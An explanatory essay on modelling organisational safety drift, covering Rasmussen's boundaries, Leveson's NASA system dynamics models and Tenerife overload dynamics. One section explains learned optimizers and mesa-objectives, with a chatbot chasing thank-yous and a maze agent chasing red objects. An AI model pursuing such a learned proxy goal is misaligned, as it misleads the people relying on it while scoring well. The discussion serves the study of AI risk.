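# System dynamics and agent-based models of safety drift, and whether they can include learned optimizers

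## What do drift, system dynamics, agent-based models and learned optimizers mean?

Safety drift is the gradual move of working practice towards conditions in which accidents happen, through steps that each seem acceptable at the time. For example, a crew might skip a check that has never found a fault, or a manager might trim a budget that has always had some slack. Safety researchers simulate drift on computers, mainly in two ways. System dynamics models the organisation as a whole, using equations to track quantities such as backlogs and staff numbers. Nancy Leveson's group at MIT built the best-known examples, which represent NASA. Agent-based models simulate individual workers and managers, and the overall pattern emerges from their interactions. In both cases, the modeller normally specifies how the simulated people decide, which is harder to do when one of the decision-makers is an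 AI system whose behaviour came from training.

### Rasmussen's account of drift

Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, gave the idea of drift much of its present form. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the possible ways of working as a space with three limits. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the organisation fails economically. Beyond the second, the workload is more than staff will accept. The third is the safety boundary, beyond which practice leads to accidents. An organisation's operating point, which is the position of its current practice relative to these limits, moves within this space.

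Management pushes the operating point away from economic failure by asking for savings, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move it towards the safety boundary. People also adjust to local conditions that change from day to day, which produces variation that Rasmussen compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. This variation has no consistent direction by itself, but he argued that, combined with the two steady pressures, it very likely produces a systematic migration towards the boundary.

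Nobody knows exactly where that boundary lies. In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen applied the picture to hospitals and pointed out that only accidents reveal the boundary's position unambiguously. Organisations therefore set their own limit some way short of where they think the danger begins. They usually move this limit inwards after a painful, public accident. During long periods without accidents, it gradually moves outwards because people cross it and nothing happens.

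Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The ship lost stability because the shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and too many passengers came aboard. Separately, operations managers under time pressure had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth had a different design, and the crew changed the docking procedure. Each department was trying to be cost-effective, and none could see how its decisions combined with the others'. Layered defences make this harder to notice, because breaching one has no visible effect and the danger depends on which others colleagues elsewhere have already breached.

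Rasmussen subtitled the paper "A modelling problem" because he thought the usual models could not represent any of this. Researchers divided an organisation into levels, each studied by its own academic discipline, and divided behaviour into tasks, decisions and errors. But a written procedure never covers everything. People fill the gaps according to effort, cost and circumstance, and they hardly ever follow rules to the letter (civil servants can strike by following every rule exactly). After an accident, an investigator will therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following established practice. This explains rather little, because something else would probably have triggered the accident later if that person had acted differently. Rasmussen also reported that people often adapted to local safety improvements in ways that cancelled them out.

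He proposed modelling the limits and pressures directly, much as a physicist describes a gas without tracing each molecule, and treating risk management as a control problem. Someone has to observe where practice lies, compare it with the limits and act on the difference. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (systems-theoretic accident model and processes), similarly treats accidents as inadequate control of safety constraints. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* groups the two as "systemic" models.

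As evidence for the picture, Rasmussen cited court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. The organisation crossed the boundary in all of these cases, so they cannot show how many others faced the same pressures and stayed clear. The picture also has no units, so it doesn't give the speed of drift or the distance to the boundary. Later researchers put the boundary into equations.

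### System dynamics

System dynamics is a way to simulate a whole system using stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. Hettinger, Kirlik and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems*, compare stocks to pails of water.

Take an engineering office with 100 open safety problems. Twelve new ones arrive each month, and the staff resolve 10% of those open at the start of the month. After one month the office has 100 + 12 − 10 = 102. In the next month the staff resolve 10.2, and the total reaches 103.8. Growth slows because a longer list means more resolutions, and it stops where 10% of the stock equals the twelve arrivals, at 120. After a year the office has 114 open problems, and after two years 118. With S for the number of open problems and t for time in months,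 the same office in continuous form is

dS/dt = 12 − 0.1 S.

A system dynamics model is a set of linked equations of this kind, which a computer solves in fixed time steps.

The backlog levels off because of a balancing loop, which is feedback that counteracts a change. A reinforcing loop is feedback that amplifies a change. Suppose a long list takes up staff time in meetings and searching, so that the share of problems they resolve each month falls by a tenth of a percentage point for every problem above 100. The backlog after the first month is still 102, so a manager could not tell from that month's totals whether her office had this reinforcing loop. After a year, though, the backlog is 126 instead of 114, and after two years it is 177 instead of 118. It never levels off, because the staff can now clear at most ten problems a month while twelve arrive.

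Delays make it worse. If she works from figures three months old, then at the end of the second year she reads 158 when the true number is 177. In the office where the number levels off, the same delay makes her figure wrong by less than one problem. Delays can also make the backlog swing up and down, even when each correction is sensible. A manager who recruits whenever the backlog is high will keep hiring after she has hired enough, because recruits need half a year of training.

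### Agent-based models

An agent-based model of this office would simulate thirty individual engineers instead of using a single equation for the backlog. Each engineer would have a state (a list of open problems, a level of skill, some habits) and a decision rule, which is the formula a simulated person or unit uses to turn information into action.

Suppose three of the thirty engineers have started closing problems without a second check, and the others copy them. While three colleagues have the habit, each of the 27 careful engineers has a 5% chance per month of picking it up. A system dynamics model represents this as a flow of 1.35 people per month, and the habit spreads along one smooth curve. In an agent-based model, only whole people can pick up the habit. In a quarter of the runs nobody does so in the first month, and if the three then transfer to another site, the habit dies out.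 In about 4% of runs, four or more engineers pick it up in the first month.

Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, compared the two kinds of model for contagious disease, using the same parameters in both. The equations produced a single path, while the agent-based runs produced a spread of outcomes, including some in which the epidemic never took off. On average, diffusion slowed as contact networks became more tightly clustered. Differences between individuals sped up the early spread, because highly connected people passed the disease on early, but reduced its total reach, because those same people soon stopped being infectious. Rahmandad and Sterman expect their results to carry over to imitation and other social contagion, which would include a copied shortcut. Earlier studies they review found that the gap in average behaviour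 between the two kinds of model practically vanishes in homogeneous populations above 100, but an office of thirty is well below that size.

They also treated the agent-based runs as real-world data and fitted the equations to them. On average, the fit was close for every network they tried. But the estimated parameters were biased where networks were highly clustered or individuals differed, and a good fit did not mean that both models would respond the same way to a new policy. A safety model that closely reproduces an organisation's past may therefore still have biased parameters or wrongly predict the effects of a new policy.

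Intuition is a poor guide to the group behavior that simple individual rules produce. *Agent-Based Modeling* (Bonabeau, 2002) describes a game for ten to forty people. Everyone secretly picks two others, A and B, and moves so as to keep A between themselves and B. The group mills about. If everyone instead tries to stay between A and B, the group gathers almost at once into a tight knot.

The extra detail in agent-based models takes more computing and makes it harder to trace a result back to its cause. A modeller with limited time who describes individuals closely usually has to leave out other parts of the system. When two models disagree, the choice of method is not always the reason. Rahmandad and Sterman describe a dispute over smallpox attacks in which an equation-based model supported mass vaccination and an agent-based one supported tracing contacts. When the first team put the second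 team's parameters into its own equations, it closely reproduced the second team's results. Rahmandad and Sterman therefore regard the two methods as regions in one space of assumptions. Bonabeau goes further and argues that a set of differential equations with one for each individual is already an agent-based model.

Safety research has used system dynamics more than agent-based models. Hettinger and colleagues searched one database and found seven simulations of workplace safety. Six used system dynamics and one used an agent-based model. They did not claim the search was comprehensive.

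### Training, rewards and learned goals

*Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* notes that agent-based modelling requires the investigator to describe and program the agents' characteristics and updating rules explicitly. A simulated engineer, for example, usually follows decision rules the modeller wrote. Bonabeau adds that sophisticated models sometimes contain neural networks or other learning techniques, so the rules can change.

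By contrast, the developers of a chatbot that answers a broadband company's customers choose a score, called the training reward, and run a procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters to raise it. This gives them a trained policy, a mapping from situations (the customer's message) to actions (the reply) that is produced by training rather than written by a modeller. The training reward could be one point whenever a customer presses a button marked "solved". Developers can also use a reward model, which is a training reward learned from human judgements. Staff compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. If the staff's judgements change, developers can retrain the reward model.

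The learned goal is what the trained system actually pursues, which may differ from the training reward. If nearly every customer who pressed the button during training had first typed a thank-you, training could produce a chatbot that aims at thank-yous. It would score about as well as one that aims at the button, until customers came along who say thanks out of politeness and leave with their line still dead.

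Such a chatbot is a learned optimizer if it internally compares possible replies and chooses the one most likely to earn thanks. A learned optimizer is a trained component that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal it acquired in training. A chatbot that has only learned many replies that worked is a trained policy but not a learned optimizer.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the distinction between the reward used in training, which they call the base objective, and the goal a trained system may acquire, which they call the mesa-objective. Their term for a learned optimizer is "mesa-optimizer". They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Because this definition concerns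 internal structure, behaviour alone does not show whether a system meets it. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does no such search, so only the person who designed it counts as an optimizer.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a maze in which every door is red during training and the agent earns one point for reaching a door. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first heads for the doors and the second for the red objects. Once training is over, the agent's actions no longer depend on the reward. For a modeller, this means that a simulated AI component that simply maximises its training reward may behave correctly in familiar conditions and wrongly elsewhere, and drift moves an organisation away from the conditions it started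 in. The argument was conceptual, and the maze is a toy example. Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions under which training produces optimizers as very poorly understood.

Machine-learning researchers also use "learned optimizer" to mean a neural network trained to update another network's parameters. Ordinary training updates them with a fixed formula. *VeLO* (2022) replaces that formula with a network that computes the updates from gradients (how the error changes with each parameter), and *Celo* (2025) continues that line of work. Hubinger and colleagues set this meaning aside, and it is not the one intended here.

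Safety modellers are used to writing down what each simulated decision-maker responds to, but a learned optimizer acts on a goal that nobody wrote down and that its developers may not know. Can system dynamics or agent-based models of safety drift represent an organisation in which a learned optimizer makes some of the decisions? Have their builders tested these models well enough for anyone to rely on the results?

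## How did Leveson's group model safety at NASA, and what did the simulations show?

Leveson's group built its models of NASA's crewed spaceflight programmes between 2004 and 2007, after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) set out to test whether engineers can model, analyse and engineer safety culture "just like physical systems". By safety culture they meant the part of an organisation's norms and values that shapes how it handles safety and risk. The group hoped to predict how NASA would respond to a budget cut or a new oversight body, much as an engineer can calculate how a bridge will bend under a heavier lorry.

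### STAMP

The models are based on STAMP, Leveson's account of accidents as the result of inadequate control of safety constraints. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe, such as the power being off whenever someone can reach a high-voltage source. Each level of an organisation imposes constraints on the level below and relies on reports from below to learn whether they hold. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a process model, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. Accidents often happen because that picture is wrong. For example, the software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut off the descent engine too early.

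Leveson and colleagues also applied STAMP to Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private companies that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the ministries responsible. The safety margin shrank through a series of decisions that each seemed safe, without anyone deciding to reduce it.

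Leveson's group added system dynamics because a chart of who controls whom can show that a reporting channel is missing, but not what pressure removed it or how long the damage takes to appear.

### The loops behind Columbia

*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes how the work began with a causal-loop diagram, in which arrows show which quantities raise or lower others. In a reinforcing loop labelled "Pushing the Limit", pressure to perform leads to more launches. When these succeed, managers expect more, and the pressure rises again. A larger balancing loop around it, "Limits to Success", keeps this from continuing indefinitely. Pressure and budget cuts lower the priority of safety work, which eventually leads to accidents that end the run of success.

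Another balancing loop describes complacency. When staff fix problems, the shuttle becomes safer and people start to regard safety as solved. They then put less effort into it, and safety declines. The decline may take years to cause an accident, and until then each successful launch makes the reduced effort look harmless.

The group turned this diagram into a simple simulation, in which risk rose unnoticed while the programme looked successful, fell after an accident, and then rose again. Balancing loops with long delays tend to oscillate like this, as when the manager keeps recruiting after she has hired enough people. Dulac and colleagues concluded that an organisation should examine safety most carefully when it seems to be doing well. Among other remedies, the group suggested having an outside body enforce safety standards so that budget and schedule pressure could not weaken them.

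The oscillation shows that these loops would produce repeated accidents, but it is weaker evidence that they did so at NASA. Although the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 fit such a cycle, two accidents also fit many other explanations.

### Nine linked submodels

The group thought the simple model was too crude to give much insight, so they built a larger one. They drew on Leveson's long association with NASA, interviews with current and former employees, accident reports, books and press articles. They had planned to analyse the shuttle programme's formal lines of authority, but found these "too much of a mess" to be useful, so they concentrated on the feedback loops instead.

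To keep the larger model understandable, Leveson and colleagues divided it into nine submodels, each of which passes its results to others.

| Submodel | What it calculates | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| Launch rate | How often the shuttle flies | Managers' expectations, backlog of flights, safety delays |
| Perceived success | How well senior managers think the programme is doing | Successful launches, accidents |
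| Resource allocation | Safety's share of the budget | Priority of safety, schedule pressure, recent accident record |
| Safety status | Prestige and authority of the safety organisation | Management priorities, resources, rewards for raising concerns |
| Knowledge, skills and staffing | Numbers and experience of safety staff | Hiring, departures, share of work contracted out |
| Safety efforts and efficacy | How well staff find and control hazards | Resources, skill, motivation, lessons learned |
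| Incident learning | How many incidents staff report, investigate and fix | Fear of reporting, workload, schedule pressure |
| Ageing and maintenance | Effective age of the shuttles | Launch rate, maintenance, upgrades |
| Technical risk | Frequency of anomalies and time between accidents | Shuttle age, inspections, hazard analysis, type of repair |

Some of these quantities, such as the number of safety staff, can be counted, but others, such as morale, have no natural unit. The model connects many of them through lookup tables, which are curves that specify how strongly one variable affects another. One table converts the programme's perceived success into the priority that managers give to safety. The appendix includes the diagrams and variable names but not the equations.

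The group tested each submodel alone before connecting it to the others, using switches that replaced inputs from other submodels with fixed values. Experts on NASA and on safety culture reviewed each submodel, and the group ran it to see whether the results were reasonable. The group also checked whether each simulated unit behaved sensibly given the information it had. For example, with no schedule or budget pressure, the resource submodel should produce a constant level of safety funding. Such tests catch coding mistakes and implausible assumptions, but a submodel can pass them and still describe NASA inaccurately.

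In the combined model's standard run, concern for safety briefly rose above concern for performance after each accident. Attention to underlying causes lasted about as long as the pause in flights. Risk dipped slightly and then kept rising as the shuttles aged and maintenance fell behind.

The group also varied how much of the work NASA gave to contractors. More contracting made little difference to risk until it reached a tipping point, after which risk rose steeply. Contractors' work needs oversight, and the staffing submodel tracks whether NASA has enough experienced people to provide it. Another contract does no visible harm while NASA has spare oversight capacity, but once that runs out, nobody properly checks the additional work or how the parts fit together. A manager who contracted out slightly more each year could therefore have a good safety record right up to the tipping point.

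### Archetypes, and the habit of fixing symptoms

Every organisation needs its own model, but some loops recur. In separate work, Karen Marais and Leveson began to collect "archetypes", loop patterns often associated with accidents, so that modellers would not have to start from nothing. *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, by Dulac, Owens and colleagues, lists the archetypes among the sources for a later NASA model.

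One recurring pattern in the model is the habit of fixing symptoms. Suppose foam comes off the shuttle's fuel tank during a launch. Engineers can just repair the foam, or they can also ask why the organisation came to treat falling foam as routine maintenance. The repair alone is quicker and lets the shuttle fly again, but in the model it has no significant effect on technical risk. The next successful launches raise perceived success, which lowers the priority of safety and leaves fewer resources for the next investigation. Schedule pressure then makes another quick repair more likely. The diagrams also link the share of such repairs to the organisation's tendency to assign blame, and fear of reporting reduces the number of problems that staff hear about.

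Leveson and colleagues simulated three policies. Risk escalated quickly when NASA fixed only symptoms, such as the foam, and was lowest when it fixed only underlying causes. Risk was in between when NASA did both, because the model assumes a fixed amount of resources and splitting them leaves both jobs partly done. The mixture might do better if NASA had a larger budget after an accident.

### The Independent Technical Authority

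The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended that NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority. Senior engineers called technical warrant holders would control the technical requirements for each system. They would have their own budgets and management chain, so the shuttle programme could not press them to save money or time. "Trusted agents" would help them while still working on projects.

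In a first simulation, Leveson and colleagues modelled the Authority by assuming that safety staff had more power, that respected people were assigned to the job, and that people no longer feared reporting problems. Risk still rose over time, but it was lower than without the Authority. They stated that the improvement came from these assumptions. The simulation therefore could not show whether a real Authority would have such effects. NASA then asked the group to analyse the risks of the actual plan.

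Before building a simulation, Dulac and colleagues defined the hazard as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident, and traced each safety requirement to the people responsible for it. This exposed some gaps and overlapping responsibilities in the plan. They then asked how each responsibility could go wrong. The Authority might approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had no influence on what NASA built. For the Chief Engineer's duty to maintain technical standards, the risks were that nobody would write the standards, that they would be inadequate, that outside pressure would weaken them, and that nobody would update them when conditions changed. The group repeated this across the organisation and listed 250 risks.

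To find out which mattered most, the group added the Authority to the shuttle model and ran a Monte Carlo analysis. They ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the inputs that described the Authority by up to 30% either side of their baseline values. The runs fell into two patterns.

The Authority succeeded in more than 75% of the simulations. In those runs, its effectiveness and credibility peaked quickly amid initial enthusiasm. They then declined slowly as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere, before levelling off. Risk stayed low for most of the simulated period.

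In the remaining runs the Authority also started well, but it soon lost effectiveness because it was short of resources, support or staff. Past a tipping point, each loss of credibility made the next more likely, and accidents became frequent. NASA gave safety more money after accidents, but by then the warrant holders had too little credibility to use it well. Overwhelmed safety staff issued many waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. The same funding at the outset might have kept the Authority out of this pattern.

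The 75% figure is the share of runs that succeeded when inputs were drawn from a range the modellers chose, not the Authority's chance of success. Varying the inputs by 50% either way, or starting from a less favourable baseline, could have given a different share. The more useful finding is that moderate differences in resources and support led to such different outcomes, although the Authority looked healthy at first in both cases.

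#### How overload reverses a loop

The way incidents are investigated helps to explain the collapse. When more incidents come in, investigators work faster and close more of them, a balancing loop that keeps the backlog under control. But the trusted agents who investigate also have project work. As cases accumulate, they start to cut corners, and poor investigations lead to less effective repairs. Eventually they can't attend to every case in time. More open cases then make their work slower and worse, which leaves still more cases open, so the loop becomes reinforcing. The same change happened in the engineering office, where the backlog kept growing because it took up staff time. Dulac and colleagues saw the bottleneck as a reason to distribute technical decisions among more people.

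#### Which warning signs come early?

NASA wanted measurements that would reveal trouble before an accident. Waivers accumulate as risk grows, but in the simulation they became noticeable only when risk was already rising rapidly, so they are a lagging indicator. The number of incidents under investigation responded sooner.

It is less clear how much sooner the number of open investigations rises. The 2005 paper lists it among possible leading indicators, meaning measurements that change before the thing they warn about. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) describes the same result as a simultaneous rise in investigations and risk. Investigations would then still rise before waivers and could warn of an accident, but they would not rise before risk does. The number can also mislead, because fewer investigations will be open if employees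 stop reporting problems to the warrant holders, even while the danger grows. The group therefore recommended combining several measurements, including counts from NASA's separate problem-reporting database.

The Authority's credibility was probably the best early indicator in the model, because it was closely tied to when risk began to rise rapidly. Since nobody can measure credibility directly, Dulac and colleagues suggested watching whether the Authority could still recruit the best engineers, reasoning that employees know which jobs are prestigious. Personnel records could provide figures on staff quality, turnover and applications.

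About three-quarters of the 250 risks corresponded to variables in the model. The group rated each of these risks low, medium or high according to how much its variable changed between runs. The Authority's credibility varied widely, for example, while the shuttles' age relative to their design life varied little. The exercise also drew attention to weak points in the plan. The Authority depended heavily on safety analyses from employees outside it, and the trusted agents, unlike the warrant holders, had no protection from project budgets and deadlines.

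### The model of Exploration Systems

In 2006 NASA's Exploration Systems directorate, which was developing new crewed spacecraft, asked the group to build it a model. The group's earlier shuttle model was mostly about operations because the shuttle was already flying. The new model covered the design stage, when neglecting a safety analysis may do no visible harm for years.

Dulac and colleagues interviewed 44 NASA employees for the 2007 report, and most interviews included a review of part of the model. They took budgets and staff numbers from public records. Interviewees estimated that an experienced recruit takes about three months to become fully productive and that a new graduate-level recruit takes up to two years.

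The model's central loop represents managers who respond to delays by applying pressure. Dulac and colleagues give the rule in the hybrid-approach paper. In symbols, it is

P = K (D − W),

where D is the share of the work that should be complete by now, W is the share that is complete, and P is the pressure that managers apply. K, the gain, sets how strongly they react.

The 2007 report illustrates the rule with a project of 1,000 tasks, planned at ten a month for 100 months, that loses 20% of its workforce in month 30. If managers do nothing, the staff complete eight tasks a month and finish about 17 months late. If pressure makes the staff complete an extra 0.1 tasks a month for every task they are behind, they do two extra tasks a month once they are 20 behind, which restores the original pace. The gap then stops growing, but it does not close, because closing it would remove the pressure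 that maintains the pace. The staff finish about two months late. Managers can eliminate the gap only if they also keep increasing the pressure for as long as any delay remains.

In the model so far, pressure helps the project catch up, and some interviewees said that a moderate amount does motivate people. The modellers then added the side effects. Exhausted staff work more slowly, so the project no longer catches up, and they make subtle mistakes that others have to correct. Hurried managers also prioritize visible hardware over safety analysis and integration (making sure the parts work together). Adding these last loops increased the share of tasks that needed redoing about tenfold.

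If Congress responds to overspending by cutting funds, it causes more delay and more overspending, while adding money eases the pressure. The same arrow in the diagram can therefore belong to either a reinforcing or a balancing loop.

In the model, senior managers can also become used to danger by judging the number of safety problems against the recent norm. Suppose reports of problems grow by 2% a month and managers compare each month with the average of the previous twelve. The latest figure will always be about 13% above that average, even though the number of reports doubles in three years. Dulac and colleagues suggest comparing the figures with those of other industries, because an outside standard does not change with the organisation's own figures.

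#### What the scenarios showed

The group ran six scenarios based on risks the interviewees had raised. In the schedule-pressure scenario, they varied the gain between 0 and 10. Enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2% and greatly reduced safety. Giving safety analyses more priority improved safety and cut costs, because designers received the results in time to avoid later rework. High schedule pressure with low safety priority also cut costs, by finishing sooner with an unsafe spacecraft, so a manager who looked only at cost could mistake a dangerous project for a well-run one.

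Another scenario tested reserves of time, money and staff. The group varied the required work by 25% either way and the resources by 20%. The simulated projects took about seven to nine years, and those with less work and more resources finished sooner and were safer. In the model, overcommitted managers increased schedule pressure, which lowered the quality of the safety analyses.

The staffing scenario concerned the shuttle's coming retirement, when Exploration Systems would inherit its budget and workforce. Unless Exploration Systems hired more civil servants, it would also inherit the shuttle program's heavy reliance on contractors. The model predicted that this reliance would make the spacecraft less safe, partly because contractors were harder to oversee and partly because the budget would pay for fewer people. The second reason depended on the assumption that a contractor costs more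 than a civil servant, which some NASA staff disputed.

In other scenarios, giving the safety organisation more power made the spacecraft much safer and took slightly more money and time. Assigning respected leaders to safety work had a similar benefit and took very little extra money or time. Frequent small changes to the requirements did almost as much damage as rare large ones.

These results depend on the model's safety score, which combines how many hazard analyses designers used, how good the analyses were, and how many designs met their safety requirements. Dulac and colleagues warn that doubling the score does not halve the number of accidents. More and better safety analysis also raises the score almost by definition, so the finding that it improves safety is weaker than the findings about cost and delay, which do not follow from how the score is defined.

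### Is safety culture like a physical system?

The mathematics of feedback applies to management too. A manager who reacts only to the current delay leaves a persistent gap, for the same reason that a simple automatic controller does. The group could derive this before looking at any NASA data. Parts of the model also use quantities that NASA records, such as hiring, retirements and budgets.

The comparison with structural engineering is much weaker for culture itself. A structural engineer can measure the stiffness of steel and use the value in the next bridge. Nobody has an equivalent measurement of how much a successful launch reduces concern for safety, and the answer might change with a new administrator. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge some of this when they model the influence of Congress and the White House, where they aimed only to become more confident that the relationships exist,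 not to establish their exact form. Leveson and colleagues also insist that NASA has many subcultures and that a model has to distinguish them. Their model separates engineers' perception of risk from senior managers', but it assigns a single level of morale to the safety organisation.

Leveson's group wrote down what each part of the Exploration model should do before running it. Someone who had not helped to build the model then set its inputs to extreme values, which exposed several logical errors. Some points on which experts disagreed had little effect on the results. The group also compared its list of risks for the Independent Technical Authority with one that NASA had produced in parallel by a conventional method. These checks give some confidence that the models represent what informed people at NASA believed, and that the conclusions follow from those beliefs.

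NASA's record offers only a hint of whether the beliefs were right. By 2007, according to Dulac and colleagues, the Authority as first designed was meeting "policy resistance", meaning side effects and reactions within the organisation were delaying, diluting or defeating it. This loosely resembles the simulated collapse. But NASA was changing its structure so quickly that the 2005 model already needed updating, and the organisation it simulated never existed long enough for a clean test.

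Another difficulty is that the runs lasted 1,000 months, or 83 years, whereas the shuttle flew for thirty. Even the successful pattern includes a serious accident around month 850, decades after the last real shuttle landed. The 2005 paper links this accident to ageing equipment, while the 2007 report says that the modellers inserted an incident near the end of each run.

The modellers reply that people should not use these simulations to predict accidents. Leveson and colleagues say they were trying to understand which factors raise risk and how, not to calculate the likelihood of an accident. The 2007 report advises readers to look for a qualitative understanding of how the organisation responds, and to compare policies instead of trusting individual numbers. According to the report, knowing that a tipping point exists can matter more than knowing exactly where it is.

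This is a reasonable defence of much of the work. A manager can learn from the contracting scenario that a good record does not prove there is spare oversight capacity, and can then count the experienced staff. But the defence gives up much of the original comparison, because engineers do rely on numbers when they decide how much load a bridge can carry. It also does not cover the group's hope that the models would serve as a "canary in the coal mine" and alert NASA to rising risk. For that, a measurement has to change early enough in the real organisation for someone to act, and the simulation can only suggest which measurements to try. Dulac and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that evaluating their indicators on the real system would take more work.

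## How have the safety boundary and sudden collapse been put into equations?

None of the nine submodels in the large NASA simulation calculates how far working practice is from the safety boundary. Rasmussen drew that boundary without giving it numbers. Severinghaus and Combs (2011), in *Improving Patient Safety*, proposed using system dynamics to model how health-care teams drift from best practice, starting from the hospital version of his picture. Morrison and Wears (2017), in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, built a system dynamics model of the picture itself.

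Morrison and Wears simulate an organisation that is under pressure to improve its performance and whose boundary of what it accepts can drift. This can push the organisation towards "flirting with the margin", where a catastrophic failure is very likely. They report that the model reproduced, in a variety of scenarios, the behaviour Rasmussen and others had described, and that their experiments suggested some ways to make the system safer.

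The model's agreement with Rasmussen suggests that the forces he named are enough to produce the drift he described, which nobody can confirm by looking at a drawing. This is a check on his logic, but the modelers worked from his account, so the agreement is not evidence that any real hospital or refinery drifts, or of how fast.

An invented example, much simpler than a full simulation, shows why it matters that the accepted boundary can move. Suppose a plant's rules allow 30 days between pump inspections. Crews are busy and always run 10% over whatever limit is in force, so they inspect every 33 days. Each quarter the managers, having seen no failures, move the limit a quarter of the way towards what the crews actually do. With L for the accepted limit and x for actual practice,

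x = 1.1 L

new L = L + 0.25 (x − L) = 1.025 L.

The managers' limit and the crews' actual inspection interval both grow by 2.5% a quarter. If pumps start to fail after 60 days without inspection, the crews' interval crosses that boundary after a little over six years. An auditor who compares practice with the rules will find the same 10% excess every time. If the managers had never moved the limit, the crews would still be inspecting every 33 days, and that excess would have done no harm.

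Stricter discipline slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If the crews exceed the limit by only 5%, practice still reaches 60 days, but it takes 13 years. Tying the limit to something outside the loop, such as measured wear on the pumps, stops the drift. If the managers respond to a failure only by resetting the limit to 30 days, they can expect the next failure about six years later.

### Overload within minutes

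*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models a much faster collapse. It starts from the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in March 1977, which killed 583 people. A bomb attack had closed the airport where both aircraft were due to land. The KLM crew had strict limits on their working hours, the runways were narrow for a 747, a cloud was drifting down the runway, and messages from the control tower were garbled. The organisational theorist Karl Weick had argued that each of these interruptions raised the crew's stress and left them less able to deal with the others. The KLM captain began his take-off without clearance and hit a Pan Am aircraft that the cloud had hidden.

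Research on disasters had concentrated on novel events, which people fail to notice or understand. At Tenerife, none of the problems was particularly new. Rudolph and Repenning saw something similar aboard the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew had seven minutes to decide how to respond to the approaching aircraft. Meanwhile they were fighting gunboats, one of their guns had jammed, and their headphones sometimes carried a different message in each ear. These cases raised the question of whether enough ordinary problems could cause a disaster without any novel ones.

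The stock in their model is the number of pending interruptions. An interruption is an unexpected event that stops people from completing an action or plan. The model includes only interruptions that people already know how to handle and can't safely ignore. The unit is the mental step, so for an experienced air traffic controller, another aircraft on the approach path adds a few units and an aircraft with severe mechanical trouble adds many. An interruption that people handle wrongly stays in the stock until they get it right.

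Three equations connect this stock to the rate at which people clear it:

desired rate = interruptions pending / desired time

stress = desired rate / normal rate

actual rate = normal rate × effect of stress

The normal rate is 10 interruptions a minute. The KLM crew wanted to leave quickly, so Rudolph and Repenning set the crew's desired time at one minute. Ten pending interruptions then produce a stress of 1, and fifteen produce a stress of 1.5. The effect of stress follows an inverted U. More stress makes people work faster up to the peak, but beyond it they lose track of what they still have to do, fixate on one interpretation of the situation and make more mistakes.

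#### Why 100% is survivable and 120% is not

Each test of the model started in balance, with interruptions arriving as fast as people resolved them, and then the arrival rate rose for a single minute. When it rose by 100%, the backlog grew, people sped up, and the system returned to normal after a brief undershoot. When it rose by 120%, people also sped up at first, but the backlog kept growing, and from about minute seven they resolved fewer interruptions than arrived. The system then collapsed, although arrivals had long since returned to normal.

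A made-up curve of the same general shape shows how this can happen. In this example, the effect of stress s is s(3 − s)/2, 10 interruptions arrive each minute, and there is no delay in noticing the backlog.

| Interruptions pending | Stress | Resolved per minute | Net change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 6.25 | +3.75 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 11.25 | −1.25 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 10 | 0 |
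| 25 | 2.5 | 6.25 | +3.75 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0 | +10 |

The backlog can stay constant at 10 or 20 pending interruptions. The balance at 10 is stable because the crew works faster when a few more are pending and more slowly when a few fewer are. The balance at 20 is unstable and marks the tipping point. With one interruption fewer, the backlog shrinks back to 10, and with one more, it grows without limit.

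If arrivals double for one minute, to 20 new interruptions, this crew ends the minute with about 19 pending and takes roughly nine minutes to get back down to 11. If arrivals rise by 120% instead, to 22, the crew ends the minute with about 21 pending and three minutes later is resolving none. Rudolph and Repenning ran a larger set of such tests on their own model and found that an infinitesimally small difference in the size of the surge could determine whether the system survived or collapsed.

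Up to the peak of the curve, which is at 15 in this example, a longer backlog makes people work faster, which is a balancing loop. Past the peak, a longer backlog slows them down, and the loop becomes reinforcing. System dynamics researchers call this a shift in loop dominance. The tipping point comes later, at 20, because a reinforcing loop can run in either direction. Between 15 and 20, the crew can still shrink the backlog, and each interruption they clear makes them faster at clearing the next. Above 20, the backlog grows and slows them further.

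#### Bad luck and spare capacity

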